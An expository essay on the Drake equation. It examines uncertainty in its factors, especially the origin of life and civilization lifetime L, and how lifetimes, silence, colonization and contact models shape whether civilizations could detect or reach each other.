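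"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with an invented example. Nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100, but only because a few draws in which most factors are high raise it. A typical draw gives about 6 civilizations, and many give less than 1.

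Sandberg and colleagues then applied this to dozens of published calculations, whose values for N ran from 0.0003 to 100 million. They picked a published value at random for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The median N was 100 and the mean was 53 million, but 30% of the results were below 1. In 10% of all results, N was below $10^{-10}$, so low that we would probably be alone in the observable universe.

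The 30% reflects the range of opinion in the field, which the method probably exaggerates somewhat. One author may include strict requirements for life in $n_e$ while another includes them in $f_l$. A random draw can combine the two low values and count the requirements twice.

### Two hundred orders of magnitude

Sandberg and colleagues also made their own estimate of how uncertain each factor is, in orders of magnitude.

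| Factor | What is known | Uncertainty in orders of magnitude (Sandberg and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | about 4 stars a year | 0.9 |
| $f_p$ | close to 1 | less than 1 |
| $n_e$ | about 0.1 to 0.9 for Sun-like stars, counting rocky planets in the habitable zone | about 2 |
| $f_l$ | one example | 200 |
| $f_i$ | one example; published guesses from 0.001 to 1 | 3 |
| $f_c$ | one example; published guesses from 0.01 to 1 | 2 |
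| $L$ | no completed example; 50 to 10 billion years | 8.3 |

The 200 comes from a simple model in which life starts by chance at some rate λ, per unit of volume and time, in a volume V of suitable material over a time t. The probability that it starts at least once is

$$f_l = 1 - e^{-\lambda V t}$$

The time available for life to begin could be anything from 10 million years, if life needs a rare geological episode, to 10 billion, a range of 3 orders of magnitude. The volume in which it could begin might be a deep ocean covering much of the planet or a thin film near a few hot springs with unusually concentrated chemicals, a range that one estimate puts at 20 orders of magnitude or more. The rest of the uncertainty comes from λ, the rate at which life begins per unit of volume and time. If the first self-copying system had to assemble by random search, the waiting time grows exponentially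 with the number of parts, so a modest change in the assumed number of parts changes the estimated rate enormously.

The simulation used a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale for λVt, the expected number of origins of life per planet. The distribution was centred on one, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting N had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance of being below 1 and a 38% chance of being below $10^{-10}$.

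### How the uncertainty divides

A short calculation shows how completely the answer depends on the range one gives to the origin of life. If a factor is log-uniform, meaning that each order of magnitude in its range is equally likely, and its range covers w orders of magnitude, the variance of its logarithm is w²/12. The variances of independent factors add up to the variance of log N. The ranges in the simulation cover 2 orders of magnitude for $R_*$, 1 each for $f_p$ and $n_e$, 3 for $f_i$, 2 for $f_c$ and 8 for L. If the range for $f_l$ covers w, then

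$$\text{share of variance due to } L = \frac{8^2}{2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + w^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 + 8^2} = \frac{64}{83 + w^2}$$

| Range of $f_l$, in orders of magnitude | Share due to L | Share due to $f_l$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 10% |
| 8 | 44% | 44% |
| 20 | 13% | 83% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Drake and Sagan are right about which factor dominates the uncertainty if life is known to start on at least one suitable planet in a thousand, but Sandberg and colleagues are right if it might start on as few as one in $10^{200}$.

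The 0.2% makes L look less important than it is, though, because most of the variance at the bottom of the table comes from differences that no one could ever observe. For example, we are alone in the observable universe whether the chance of life per planet is $10^{-50}$ or $10^{-150}$.

In the simulation, whether other civilizations exist at all depends mostly on the origin of life. If life is common, their number depends mostly on L. The simulation's distribution is centred on one origin of life per planet, so in half of all cases life starts on most suitable planets and $f_l$ is close to 1. In that half, the median N is about 3,000, and L accounts for 77% of the remaining variance. In nearly all of the other half, the Galaxy has no civilizations.

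### Is the range believable?

The figure of 200 depends on the assumption of random search, and chemistry may not work that way. Sandberg and colleagues took this idea from a puzzle about proteins. A protein folding at random would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to reach the right shape, but real proteins fold quickly because their chemistry guides them. Something similar could have guided the first steps towards life. They reply that evolution produced the proteins that fold well, and that nothing had evolved before life began. Any guidance would therefore have had to come from some unknown form of self-organization.

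I think of the 200 as a measure of how many models we cannot rule out.

 
A laboratory demonstration of a plausible route from simple chemicals to a self-copying system could remove most of them at once.

The centre of the distribution is also arbitrary, as Sandberg and colleagues admit. They chose one origin of life per planet because it is generous to life, which makes their case harder to establish. Raising the centre by ten orders of magnitude changes the result little. Setting every other factor to its most optimistic published value also changes it little, still leaving a 41% chance that N is below 1.

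If we keep the paper's other assumptions but cut the standard deviation for the origin of life from 50 orders of magnitude to 10, the chance that N is below 1 falls only from 52% to about 40%. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 38% to about 10%. The case for a possibly empty Galaxy therefore needs only moderate doubt about the origin of life, while the case for a possibly empty universe depends on the very long tail of the distribution.

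### Removing L from the question

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, avoided L by changing the question. Instead of asking how many civilizations exist now, they asked how many have ever existed. A civilization that lasted a century counts as much as one that lasted a billion years, so the lifetime drops out:

$$A = N_{ast} \times f_{bt}$$

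A is the number of technological species that have ever arisen, $N_{ast}$ is the number of planets in habitable zones, and $f_{bt}$ is the chance that such a planet ever produces a technological species. They took $2 \times 10^{22}$ stars in the observable universe and 0.2 habitable-zone planets per star, which gives $4 \times 10^{21}$ planets. They then asked how small $f_{bt}$ would have to be for humanity to be the only case ever. To be conservative, they set A at 0.01, so that only one in a hundred reruns of cosmic history would produce a technological species. This gives

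$$f_{bt} = \frac{0.01}{4 \times 10^{21}} = 2.5 \times 10^{-24}$$

They call this the pessimism line. The Milky Way alone has 60 billion habitable-zone planets, so A reaches 1 there when the chance per planet is one in 60 billion.

In NASA's *Are We Alone in the Universe?*, Frank calls it "astonishingly likely" that other advanced civilizations have existed. The calculation does not show this, because it gives only a threshold, and one also needs a reason to think the true probability lies above it. $10^{-24}$ seems absurdly small to Frank, but far smaller values are common in the distribution that Sandberg and colleagues used.

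Without L, however, the equation cannot estimate whether there is anyone to detect now, as Sullivan acknowledges in the same article. Even if a thousand civilizations have arisen in our Galaxy, all of them are probably gone if each lasted only ten thousand years.

In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (March 2026), Max Baak and Hella Snoek set a lower limit on n, the expected number of civilizations active now in the observable universe. They treat humanity as an observation that any theory has to explain. The chance of at least one civilization is $1 - e^{-n}$, which falls to 5% at n = 0.051, so they reject any lower value with 95% confidence. The same limit for the Galaxy alone is only $8 \times 10^{-13}$, because a civilization could have arisen in any of the other galaxies instead.

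Because the count covers only active civilizations, the limit applies to the product of $f_{bt}$ and L. If L is 10,000 years, a civilization is active for about a millionth of cosmic history, so with Frank and Sullivan's number of planets, $f_{bt}$ must be at least about $10^{-17}$. If L is longer, $f_{bt}$ can be proportionally smaller.

Baak and Snoek's limit would also remove the long tail in the simulation by Sandberg and colleagues. When they reran that simulation without the limit, they got a 26% chance that the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is below 1. With the limit, the chance fell to 2.4%. For the Galaxy, it fell from 48% to 32%. Their starting figure of 26% is lower than the original 38%, apparently because they used a standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude. Correcting this would not change the result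 much, since the limit removes the tail anyway.

The conclusion depends on whether our existence counts as evidence. Baak and Snoek follow Daniel Whitmire, who rejects Carter's argument. Whitmire reasons that if a coin lands heads many times in a row, we judge whether it is fair by how likely the run was beforehand, even though the run has already happened. He thinks we should judge theories about life the same way, by how likely they made our existence.

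The comparison is incomplete because nobody could have observed a universe without observers, whereas someone could have watched the coin land tails. The universe may also extend far beyond what we can see. If it is large enough, civilizations arise somewhere even when the expected number per observable region is $10^{-50}$, and each finds itself alone in its region. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that the premise is disputed. Without it, the limit of 0.051 no longer follows, but Frank and Sullivan's line still marks where solitude becomes likely.

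### The sense in which L is neglected

People have discussed L since at least 1961, when Otto Struve toasted it, and Sagan and von Hoerner argued about it. Frank describes it in the NASA article as "still completely unknown", and Sandberg and colleagues gave it the second-widest range of any factor.

L is uncertain by about eight orders of magnitude, but it has had no measurement programme comparable to those for planets. NASA built a space telescope to count habitable-zone planets and is planning another, the Habitable Worlds Observatory, to look for signs of life on them. Forty-six people wrote the review by Fernandes and colleagues, which concerns a quantity uncertain by about one order of magnitude. Bergsten and colleagues imaged 198 stars over two years to find a correction of 20% to 50%. Prantzos also criticizes this emphasis, and notes that the astronomical part of the equation is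 the only one that is "reasonably well studied".

Some of this imbalance is justified, because astronomers have thousands of planets within reach to count but no sample of civilizations whose lifetimes have ended. The origin of life is in between. Wandel points out that if astronomers search the atmospheres of many suitable planets for gases produced by life, the fraction that have them gives a rough value for $f_l$, and finding none among a thousand would suggest that $f_l$ is below about one in a thousand. Such a search would provide a measurement, although it could mislead because oxygen can also form without life.

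Finding even one independent origin of life nearby would make the extremely low values of $f_l$ very hard to believe, which would remove most of the 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in that factor. L would then probably be the largest remaining uncertainty in the equation, as Drake and Sagan assumed it was from the start.

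## How lifetimes decide whether civilizations can make contact

Whether civilizations can reach each other depends on how far apart they are and how far a signal or ship can travel before its senders disappear, so it cannot be determined from N alone. The lifetime of civilizations, L, affects both distances. If civilizations last ten times as long, ten times as many exist at any moment, so neighbours are closer together, and each has ten times as long to cross the gap.

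### How far away the neighbours are

Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, condensed the seven factors into three:

$$N = R_{\text{ASTRO}} \times f_{\text{BIOTEC}} \times L$$

$R_{\text{ASTRO}}$ is his rate of 0.1 new habitable planets a year, and $f_{\text{BIOTEC}}$ is the fraction of them that produce a technological civilization.

He then treats the Galaxy as a thin disc with a radius R of about 40,000 light years and gives each of the N civilizations an equal circular share of it. Each share has a radius of R/√N, so the typical distance between neighbours is

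$$D = \frac{2R}{\sqrt{N}}$$

This works for up to about a thousand civilizations. Beyond that, the thickness of the disc starts to matter and D shrinks more slowly, as the cube root of N. Even 100,000 civilizations would be about 700 light years apart.

Suppose that 1% of habitable planets produce technology. One civilization then arises every thousand years, and L decides the rest.

| L in years | N | Distance between neighbours, in light years | Distance light travels in L, divided by D |
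|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 35,800 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 25,300 | 0.4 |
| 18,600 | 19 | 18,600 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 8,000 | 12.5 |

A signal can just cross the typical gap between civilizations within one lifetime if L is about 18,600 years. If L is shorter, a civilization has usually gone by the time its first signal reaches a neighbour. If L is 5,000 years, making it 3.7 times as long or making technology 51 times as common would be enough for a signal to cross the gap within one lifetime.

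A conversation takes longer, because the question and the answer must each cross the distance between the civilizations. L must exceed 2D/c, where c is the speed of light. In this example, the minimum L is about 29,500 years, with 29 civilizations in the Galaxy. Prantzos puts the minimum for any two-way contact at about 10,000 years, even if every habitable planet produces technology. His formulas, however, give 6,000 to 7,000 years. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) gives about 3,000 years.

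These thresholds are rough. Randomly scattered civilizations are sometimes close together, and the average distance to the nearest one is about 0.44 times D. Using that distance instead of D would lower the 18,600 years in the example to about 11,000. Prantzos's assumption that all civilizations have similar lifetimes matters more.

### Spreading by ship

The effect of L is just as strong for civilizations that travel. In his 2020 simulations, Prantzos placed between 2 and 1,000 civilizations at random in the Galaxy and let each one settle the planets around it for as long as it lasted. Colonies send out the next ships, after a pause to establish themselves, so the edge of the settled region moves more slowly than the ships do. If the edge moves at speed v, the settled regions together cover this fraction of the Galaxy:

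$$F = \frac{N (vL)^2}{3R^2}$$

The 3 is there because the civilizations have different ages. The oldest has a region of radius vL, but most are younger, and the average region has a third of the largest one's area. F is also the chance that a randomly chosen star, such as the Sun, lies inside somebody's region. (When F comes out above 1, the regions overlap.)

The fraction of the Galaxy that civilizations cover, F, grows as the cube of their lifetime, L, because the number of civilizations, N, is also proportional to L. While the regions are smaller than the thickness of the disc, they grow in three dimensions and F grows as the fourth power of L. For example, 1,000 civilizations expanding at a thousandth of the speed of light would cover about one part in 16,000 of the Galaxy if they lasted 100,000 years, and all of it if they lasted 10 million years.

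At that speed, civilizations could fill the Galaxy if they lasted about 630,000 years and every habitable planet produced technology. If only one planet in a million did, they would have to last about 36 million years. Prantzos emphasizes the lifetime, L, because a fraction a million times smaller requires lifetimes only 57 times longer.

The result depends on the edge of the settled region advancing at a steady speed. Prantzos notes that in some other models settlement spreads by diffusion, like ink in water, so the radius grows only as the square root of time and L matters less. He also assigns a single lifetime to a civilization and all its colonies. But colonies many light years apart might survive a disaster that destroyed their home planet, so expansion could itself lengthen L.

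### When contact grows as the cube of L

Kohji Tsumura, an astronomer at Tohoku University in Japan, wrote a series of four papers in 2026 that treat civilizations as the nodes of a network. Tsumura (2026), in *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks*, defines the contactability, η, as the average number of other civilizations within the distance a signal travels in one lifetime. In a uniform disc, with P for the production rate,

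$$\eta = N\left(\frac{cL}{R}\right)^2 = \frac{P\,c^2 L^3}{R^2}$$

One factor of L comes from the number of civilizations and two come from the area their signals cover.

With a production rate of 0.015 civilizations a year, which Tsumura calls optimistic, and a disc radius of 50,000 light years, η reaches 1 when L is about 5,500 years and N is 83. The chance that a civilization has nobody within reach is $e^{-\eta}$, which is then 37%. Halving L raises this chance to 88%, and doubling L lowers it to 0.03%. Once L reaches about 9,000 years, η is about 4.5 and chains of contacts link a large share of the Galaxy's civilizations into one network. The real Galaxy is denser towards its centre, so civilizations there could belong to such a network while those near the edge remained isolated.

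The cube law assumes that a signal remains detectable however far it travels. In practice, signals fade. In *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks* (2026), Tsumura separates the distance light covers in a lifetime from the detection range d, which depends on the transmitter and the receiver. Contactability is now the number of active civilizations within d:

$$\eta = N\left(\frac{d}{R}\right)^2 = \frac{P\,L\,d^2}{R^2}$$

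If d grows in proportion to L, η again follows the cube law. If d is fixed, a longer lifetime adds neighbours without extending reach, so η grows only in proportion to L. Doubling L from the point where η is 1 then leaves 14% of civilizations isolated, compared with 0.03% under the cube law.

There is no obvious reason for range to grow in exact proportion to lifetime. A civilization might build stronger transmitters as it ages, or it might switch to cable and become harder to hear. Even in the most favourable case, the cube law stops holding once signals reach across the whole Galaxy, because a longer L can then only increase the number of civilizations.

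### Hearing a signal and getting a reply

Tsumura's earlier models assumed that all the civilizations in contact existed at the same time. *Spacetime Contactability* lets them start at different times. In this model, signals from an average of η other civilizations are already arriving when a new one begins. Signals from another η begin to arrive during its lifetime, so it can hear an average of 2η in total.

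Far fewer of these contacts may allow an exchange. For a reply to arrive in time, the two civilizations must be closer than half the distance light travels in one lifetime, L, and their lifetimes must overlap enough. The table follows from Tsumura's formulas when η is 1 and all civilizations have the same lifetime.

| Detection range, in light-lifetimes | Civilizations heard over a lifetime | Of these, able to complete an exchange | Chance that a detected sender is still transmitting |
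|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.87 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 8% |

Better telescopes extend the range and let a civilization hear more of its neighbours, but once the range passes half a light-lifetime they add no further exchanges. The number of possible exchanges then depends only on the production rate, the size of the Galaxy and L:

$$\text{exchanges} = \frac{P\,c^2 L^3}{3R^2}$$

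The cube law applies here too, even if the range does not grow. With long-range equipment, the number of civilizations one can hear is proportional to L, but the number one can talk to is proportional to L cubed. Doubling L would double the number one can hear and multiply the number one can talk to by eight.

Short-lived civilizations could still pass messages on if each one repeated whatever it received. A civilization that hears a message late in its lifetime has little time to forward it, but one that arises while the message is arriving can repeat it for its whole lifetime, so the chain can continue long after the original sender has gone. In Tsumura's simulations, such chains spread across a uniform galaxy once η reaches about 1.1 to 1.5, for ranges up to one light-lifetime. This assumes that every recipient cooperates. If only one in ten did, η would have to be about ten times higher.

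### Signals from civilizations that have ended

A signal can arrive after its sender has gone. We would detect it normally, but nobody would be there to receive a reply. The last column of the table reflects this point, which comes from Grimaldi and colleagues' *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy*.

Whether a sender is still active when we hear it depends on its distance. If its signal takes a tenth of its lifetime to reach us, the sender is still active for 90% of the time we can hear it. A sender whose signal takes longer than its lifetime to arrive has always stopped transmitting before we hear it. When the detection range is long, most of the area within it is far from the receiver, which is why few of the detected senders in the bottom row are still active.

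Signals crossing the Galaxy can outlast their senders by at most about 100,000 years, but objects can last much longer. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, point out that how long a technosignature lasts is almost independent of how long its makers last. According to passages quoted on the website Centauri Dreams, they think humanity's Voyager and Pioneer probes could last for millions or even billions of years.

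### Why a detected civilization is likely to be long-lived

A few very long-lived civilizations can dominate the mean lifetime, as they did in Drake's estimates. Long-lived civilizations are also overrepresented among those we could detect, because one that lasts a million years is a thousand times more likely to exist at a given moment than one that lasts a thousand years.

*Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) compares civilizations to trees in an old forest. Trees that live for more than a thousand years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow there, but 10% of those standing when someone visits.

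Write ℓ for the lifetime of one civilization, p(ℓ) for the distribution of lifetimes among all civilizations that ever arise, and L for the mean, as before. The distribution among those detectable at a random moment is

$$p_{\text{det}}(\ell) = \frac{\ell\, p(\ell)}{L}$$

and its mean is the average of ℓ² divided by L. Kipping and colleagues assume a constant hazard rate, which makes the lifetimes exponentially distributed. In that case 37% of all civilizations outlast the mean, but 74% of the detectable ones do, and the average lifetime of a detectable civilization is 2L.

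The effect is much larger when lifetimes vary more widely. In the earlier example, 99 civilizations last a century for every one that lasts 990,000 years. The mean lifetime of all these civilizations is about 10,000 years, but the mean lifetime of those present at a given moment is about 980,000 years.

Kipping and colleagues also asked whether the first civilization we detect will be older than ours. They started with a broad range of possible mean lifetimes, up to some maximum, and then gave less weight to those that would make it surprising for humanity to have lasted this long. If the maximum is more than about 2.7 times our civilization's present age, the first one we detect will probably be older. If we take our technological age to be 100 years, the maximum only has to be more than about 270 years.

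Contact inequality, the disproportionate share of first contacts made by older civilizations, can be measured with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for wealth. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the ages of detected civilizations, it is always at least 0.5, and it is 0.57 if humanity's present age is the median for all civilizations. In that case, the oldest 1% of civilizations make about 4% of first contacts.

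The inequality is modest in the main example. The argument shows that we would find million-year civilizations disproportionately often if they existed, but it doesn't show that they exist. Drake's poll of his audiences had the same limitation.

The effect could also reverse if civilizations become much harder to detect as they age. Kipping and colleagues doubt that this is common, because others could still detect our energy use, satellites and pollution even if our radio leakage stopped. Their ℓ counts only detectable years, so they treat a society's lifetime as over if it goes completely silent.

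### When long-lived civilizations are also easier to hear

Kipping and colleagues expected the inequality to be stronger if long-lived civilizations also build more powerful transmitters, but they could not solve that case. Tsumura simulated it in *Lifetime Distributions in Galactic Civilization Networks* (December 2026), the last paper of his series. He compared two populations with the same average detection area (the area within which others can hear a civilization) and the same widely varying lifetimes, whose standard deviation equaled their mean.

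In the first population, every civilization had the same range. The number detectable at any moment was the same as if all had lasted the mean lifetime, and the region of the Galaxy that relayed messages could reach hardly changed. In the second population, each civilization's range was proportional to its lifetime. The number detectable rose by a factor of 3.1, and relayed messages reached about 13,000 light years farther from the centre of the Galaxy. The contactability needed for a large network, counting pairs in which at least one civilization can hear the other, fell by about 80%.

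A civilization's contribution to the number we can detect is proportional to its lifetime multiplied by the area over which it can be detected. If detection range grows in proportion to lifetime, this contribution grows as the cube of lifetime, and the long-lived minority counts for far more. The mean is the only information about lifetimes required to calculate N with the Drake equation, but estimating how many civilizations we could detect also requires knowing whether the longer-lived ones can be detected from farther away.

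### Whether to search for the long-lasting signs

Balbi and Ćirković think searches should be guided by this selection effect. They simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light years of Earth. Not knowing how long such signs last, they treated every order of magnitude of lifetime up to a billion years as equally likely. They kept only the signs whose light would be reaching Earth today. Nearly all of these were very long-lived, whether the signs had appeared at a steady rate or mostly when habitable planets reached the right age.

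The share of detectable technosignatures that are long-lived depends heavily on the assumed distribution of durations. If durations range from one year to a billion years and each order of magnitude is equally likely, about one technosignature in nine lasts more than 100 million years. Weighting by duration raises that share to about 90% among detectable technosignatures. Someone who doubts that anything technological lasts 100 million years would reject the one-in-nine figure, and the 90% figure would no longer follow.

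Balbi and Ćirković sort technosignatures into three types, which last about a thousand, a million and a billion years. At any moment, a sign of the longest type is about a million times as likely to be present as one of the shortest. They therefore recommend searching for giant structures around stars, durable beacons and interstellar probes, even if these are rare. The advice is good if more than about one technosignature in a million is of the longest type, but nobody knows whether that is so. If the longest type is rarer than that, most of the signs we could detect would be short-lived.

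They also treat every sign as either detectable or not, regardless of its strength. A long-lasting sign helps a search only if it is visible from a useful distance. A dead probe may drift between the stars for a billion years, but it is far harder to notice than a radar beam that lasts for a century.

### Older planets may not be ahead of us

In a study published in September 2026, a team led by Chris Doughty of Northern Arizona University proposed that evolution advances with the total amount of photosynthesis on a planet and not simply with time (NAU Review, *Is a nearby advanced alien civilization out there*, 2026). If so, life on planets around stars billions of years older than the Sun may not have had a head start on life on Earth. People often expect other civilizations to be far older than ours because there are many such stars.

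Most of the nearby planets that might have liquid water orbit red dwarfs, so they get dim light, often on only one side. Doughty and colleagues used simulated climates to estimate plant growth on 29 of these planets. TRAPPIST-1e is 40 light years away and several billion years older than Earth, but the researchers estimate that life there would have captured only 21% as much carbon as life on Earth has. Life on Earth had captured more than that before vascular plants evolved, so they conclude that any life on TRAPPIST-1e may still be microbial.

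The hypothesis rests partly on the fact that warm, wet places on Earth have more species than cold, dry ones. This present-day pattern in diversity may be weak evidence of how quickly intelligence evolves. The sample also covers only our immediate neighbourhood, and the handicap does not apply to old planets around Sun-like stars, which get as much light as Earth does.

If the hypothesis is right, the production rate near us is lower and the first civilizations appear later, but they last just as long. The hypothesis could still weaken the expectation that a detected civilization will be older than ours, which assumes that civilizations have been arising for much longer than they last. If most planets are only now reaching the stage at which civilizations arise, even civilizations that will last a billion years would still be young.

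## Social behaviour that the equation leaves inside two factors

Civilizations might never transmit, or might go quiet while they prosper, collapse and recover, or settle other planets. The Drake equation has no separate terms for these possibilities, which all fall under $f_c$, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and L, how long they stay detectable. Contact models usually assume that a civilization starts transmitting, continues for L years and stops.

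### Choosing whether to transmit

Humanity mostly listens for signals from other civilizations rather than sending its own. Ben Finney, an anthropologist who joined NASA's SETI team in the mid-1980s, recalls in *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (Vakoch, 2014) that the researchers avoided even talking about sending messages because they feared that public alarm about hostile aliens would turn Congress against them. If nine civilizations in ten also only listened and gave off no other sign, $f_c$ and N would both fall to a tenth of what they would otherwise be, and if all of them did so, there would be nothing for any of them to detect.

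Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, gives other reasons for silence. A civilization might be timid or incurious, lack the money, have a religion that forbids transmitting, or have given up after a long wait. Even a willing sender may be pointing its transmitter elsewhere. Suppose an alien transmitter points at Earth for ten minutes every five years, and a telescope on Earth points back for ten minutes every five years. If both do so at random times, their sessions overlap about once in 660,000 years.

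A society that never sends a message may still be detectable from its city lights, waste heat or industrial chemicals in its atmosphere. Gertz therefore thinks $f_c$ could also be much larger than Drake supposed.

### Falling silent without dying out

Earth's radio leakage is fading. *Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (Voros, 2014) explains that early television stations aimed powerful analogue signals at the horizon, where the viewers lived, and the signals continued into space. Satellites now send weak digital beams down to particular regions. Voros expects the leakage to become almost impossible to pick out from background noise, apart from some radar and navigation beacons. Humanity could then survive for a very long time and still have a short L.

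The end of analogue television hides us only from listeners with far better telescopes than ours. *Starry Messages* (Carrigan, 2010) cites an estimate that equipment like ours could detect an ordinary strong television transmission from about one light year away, and the nearest star is four light years away. The Square Kilometre Array, a much more sensitive radio telescope, would extend the range to about four light years, enough to reach one or two stars. By contrast, the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico was detectable from 3,000 light years away, but only along its narrow beam, and it stopped when the telescope collapsed in 2020.

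A civilization may also stop signalling because it loses interest or money. NASA's SETI programme began observing in October 1992 and was meant to run for a decade, but Congress cut its funding after a year. Carrigan notes that few technological signals on Earth have continued for more than a century. Gertz imagines a society that signals for a few thousand years and then stops for a few thousand to wait for an answer. If it spends half its time transmitting, only half its lifetime counts towards L.

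In *Likelihood of Contact Depends on the Lifetimes of Civilizations*, the astronomer Alan Penny suggests that evolution could end a species' interest in radio. He says genetic changes in the brain may have produced modern human thinking only 3,000 years ago, and further changes could end it about as quickly. The case of Aboriginal Australians, which Denning (2006) discusses for another purpose in *Ten Thousand Revolutions*, counts strongly against this. They lived in almost complete isolation for 40,000 years, yet they have the same linguistic, artistic and mathematical abilities as everyone else. A genetic change 3,000 years ago could hardly have reached them. Societies may well lose interest in radio within a few thousand years, but culture alone could cause that.

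### A second civilization on the same planet

The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin objects that the equation allows each planet only one civilization. Zubrin (2018), in *Mistakes in the Drake Equation*, expects that the survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild a global civilization within 1,000 years. If an asteroid killed all of us, he thinks a new technological species would evolve within 10 to 40 million years, since our own ancestors of 30 million years ago were no more intelligent than otters. He takes 20 million years as the regeneration time, $t_r$, and writes

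$$N = n_b\,\frac{L}{t_r}$$

where $n_b$ is the number of planets with a mature biosphere, which he puts at two billion. If L is 50,000 years, N is 5 million. The ordinary Drake equation, with inputs that Zubrin chose as an illustration, gives 400.

Most of this increase comes from assuming that civilizations arise repeatedly on the same planet. The inputs to his ordinary calculation also imply about two billion planets with life over the Galaxy's ten billion years. If each produces a civilization every 20 million years, instead of at most one in total, N is 500 times larger. He also drops the fractions for intelligence and technology, which he had set at 0.2 each, and this accounts for the remaining factor of 25.

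Zubrin's regeneration time of 20 million years looks too short given Earth's history. By Gertz's figures, multicellular animals have existed for roughly the last 15% of the history of life, or nearly 600 million years. At that rate they should have produced almost 30 technological species, but we know of only one. If we count only the 65 million years since the dinosaurs died out, we would expect about three, which is easier to reconcile with the one we know of.

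Recovery by the same species is more plausible, but it is easy to miscount. Suppose a species has ten detectable periods of 500 years, separated by gaps of 1,000 years. N is the same whether these are treated as ten civilizations with an L of 500 years or as one with an L of 5,000 years. Including the gaps would raise the single civilization's L to 14,000 years and make N almost three times too large.

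### Settling other stars

Walters, Hoover and Kotra (1981), in *Colonització interstellar*, the Catalan translation of a paper from 1980, proposed an extra factor, C, for settlement. It is the average number of inhabited systems that each original civilization produces, including its own. They assumed that ships travel at 1% of the speed of light for at most 1,000 years, which gives a range of ten light years. They also assumed that colonists settle only where native life has already made the air breathable, which is true of at most about 7% of stars. If a fraction $f_x$ of civilizations want to colonize, this gives roughly

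$$C \approx 1 + 10 f_x$$

Walters and colleagues concluded that colonization does not strongly affect the equation's result, because N rises only about tenfold even if every civilization wants to colonize.

Their result is fragile, because a small increase in the ships' range would overturn it. Colonies in this model found further colonies, so the total depends on q, the average number that each one founds. If q is below 1, each wave of colonies is smaller than the last, and the total is roughly $1 + q + q^2 + \dots = 1/(1-q)$. A total of ten implies that q is about 0.9. If ships could travel 11 light years instead of ten, they would have a third more stars within range, which would raise q to about 1.2. Settlement would then continue to the edge of the Galaxy.

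Zubrin assumed faster ships, travelling at 5% of the speed of light, and got about 300 settled systems per civilization when L is 50,000 years, but only 2.4 when L is 10,000 years. The volume a civilization can settle grows as the cube of its lifetime, so no single value of C works for every L. Walters and colleagues suggested that motives also depend on L, with $f_x$ approaching 1 if civilizations last long enough.

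The physicist and novelist David Brin wanted a more thorough revision. In *The Great Silence* (1983), he argued that spacefaring species or their machines should already be present throughout the Galaxy if slow interstellar travel is possible. His *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (Cato Unbound, 2014) lists the terms that an expanded equation needs. These include the speed of settlement, which some sceptics set at zero, the average lifetime of each colonized site, and a detectability cross-section, which measures how easy a civilization is to notice. Giving each site its own lifetime lets the equation describe a civilization that outlives all of its planets.

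Drake doubted that much settlement would happen. In *N is neither very small nor very large* (1980), he argued that founding even one colony would take enough energy to support hundreds of millions of individuals for hundreds of years. He later estimated that colonizing another star system takes at least ten million times as much energy as colonizing new land on the same planet. These energy requirements are a good argument against emigration as a cure for overcrowding, but a weaker argument that no society would found a few colonies for some other reason, such as escaping a dying star.

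### When contact prolongs survival

Sagan and von Hoerner thought that messages from older societies might help newer ones survive. If they do, L depends on N, so N appears on both sides of the equation.

A simple example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that one civilization arises every century. Each lasts 1,000 years on its own, but a million years if another civilization is already transmitting within range. Without any help, N is 10. If the range is 100 light years, almost no civilization has a neighbour close enough to help, and N stays near 10. If the range is 1,000 light years, a few civilizations get help, survive longer and help others, and N grows until it levels off near 10,000. A tenfold increase in range therefore raises N about a thousandfold without any change in the production rate.

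### Drake's reply

Drake thought the existing seven factors could cover every proposed addition. The proposal he received most often was a factor for bad decisions by politicians, which he placed in L. The seven factors can cover all these proposals, but only if their meanings change.

| Behaviour | Where it fits | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Listening without transmitting | $f_c$ | count only civilizations that give off a detectable sign |
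| Growing quieter, or signalling on and off | $L$ | add up only the detectable years |
| Several civilizations on one planet | $f_c$ | allow the "fraction" to exceed 1 |
| Settlement | $f_c$ | allow it to exceed 1 and to depend on L |
| Help from neighbours | $L$ | solve for L and N together |

A more serious problem arises when someone estimates $f_c$ and L separately and then multiplies them. Suppose that half of all technological civilizations broadcast and last 100 years, while the other half are silent and last a million. The fraction that broadcasts is 0.5, and the average lifetime of all civilizations is 500,050 years. Multiplying these gives

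$$0.5 \times 500{,}050 = 250{,}025$$

detectable years per civilization. But the silent half contribute nothing, so the true figure is

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50$$

If one technological civilization arises each year, the Galaxy contains 50 detectable civilizations, and the first calculation is wrong by a factor of 5,000. Drake's reply holds only if L is averaged over detectable civilizations alone. L is then 100 years, and 0.5 × 100 gives the correct number, 50.

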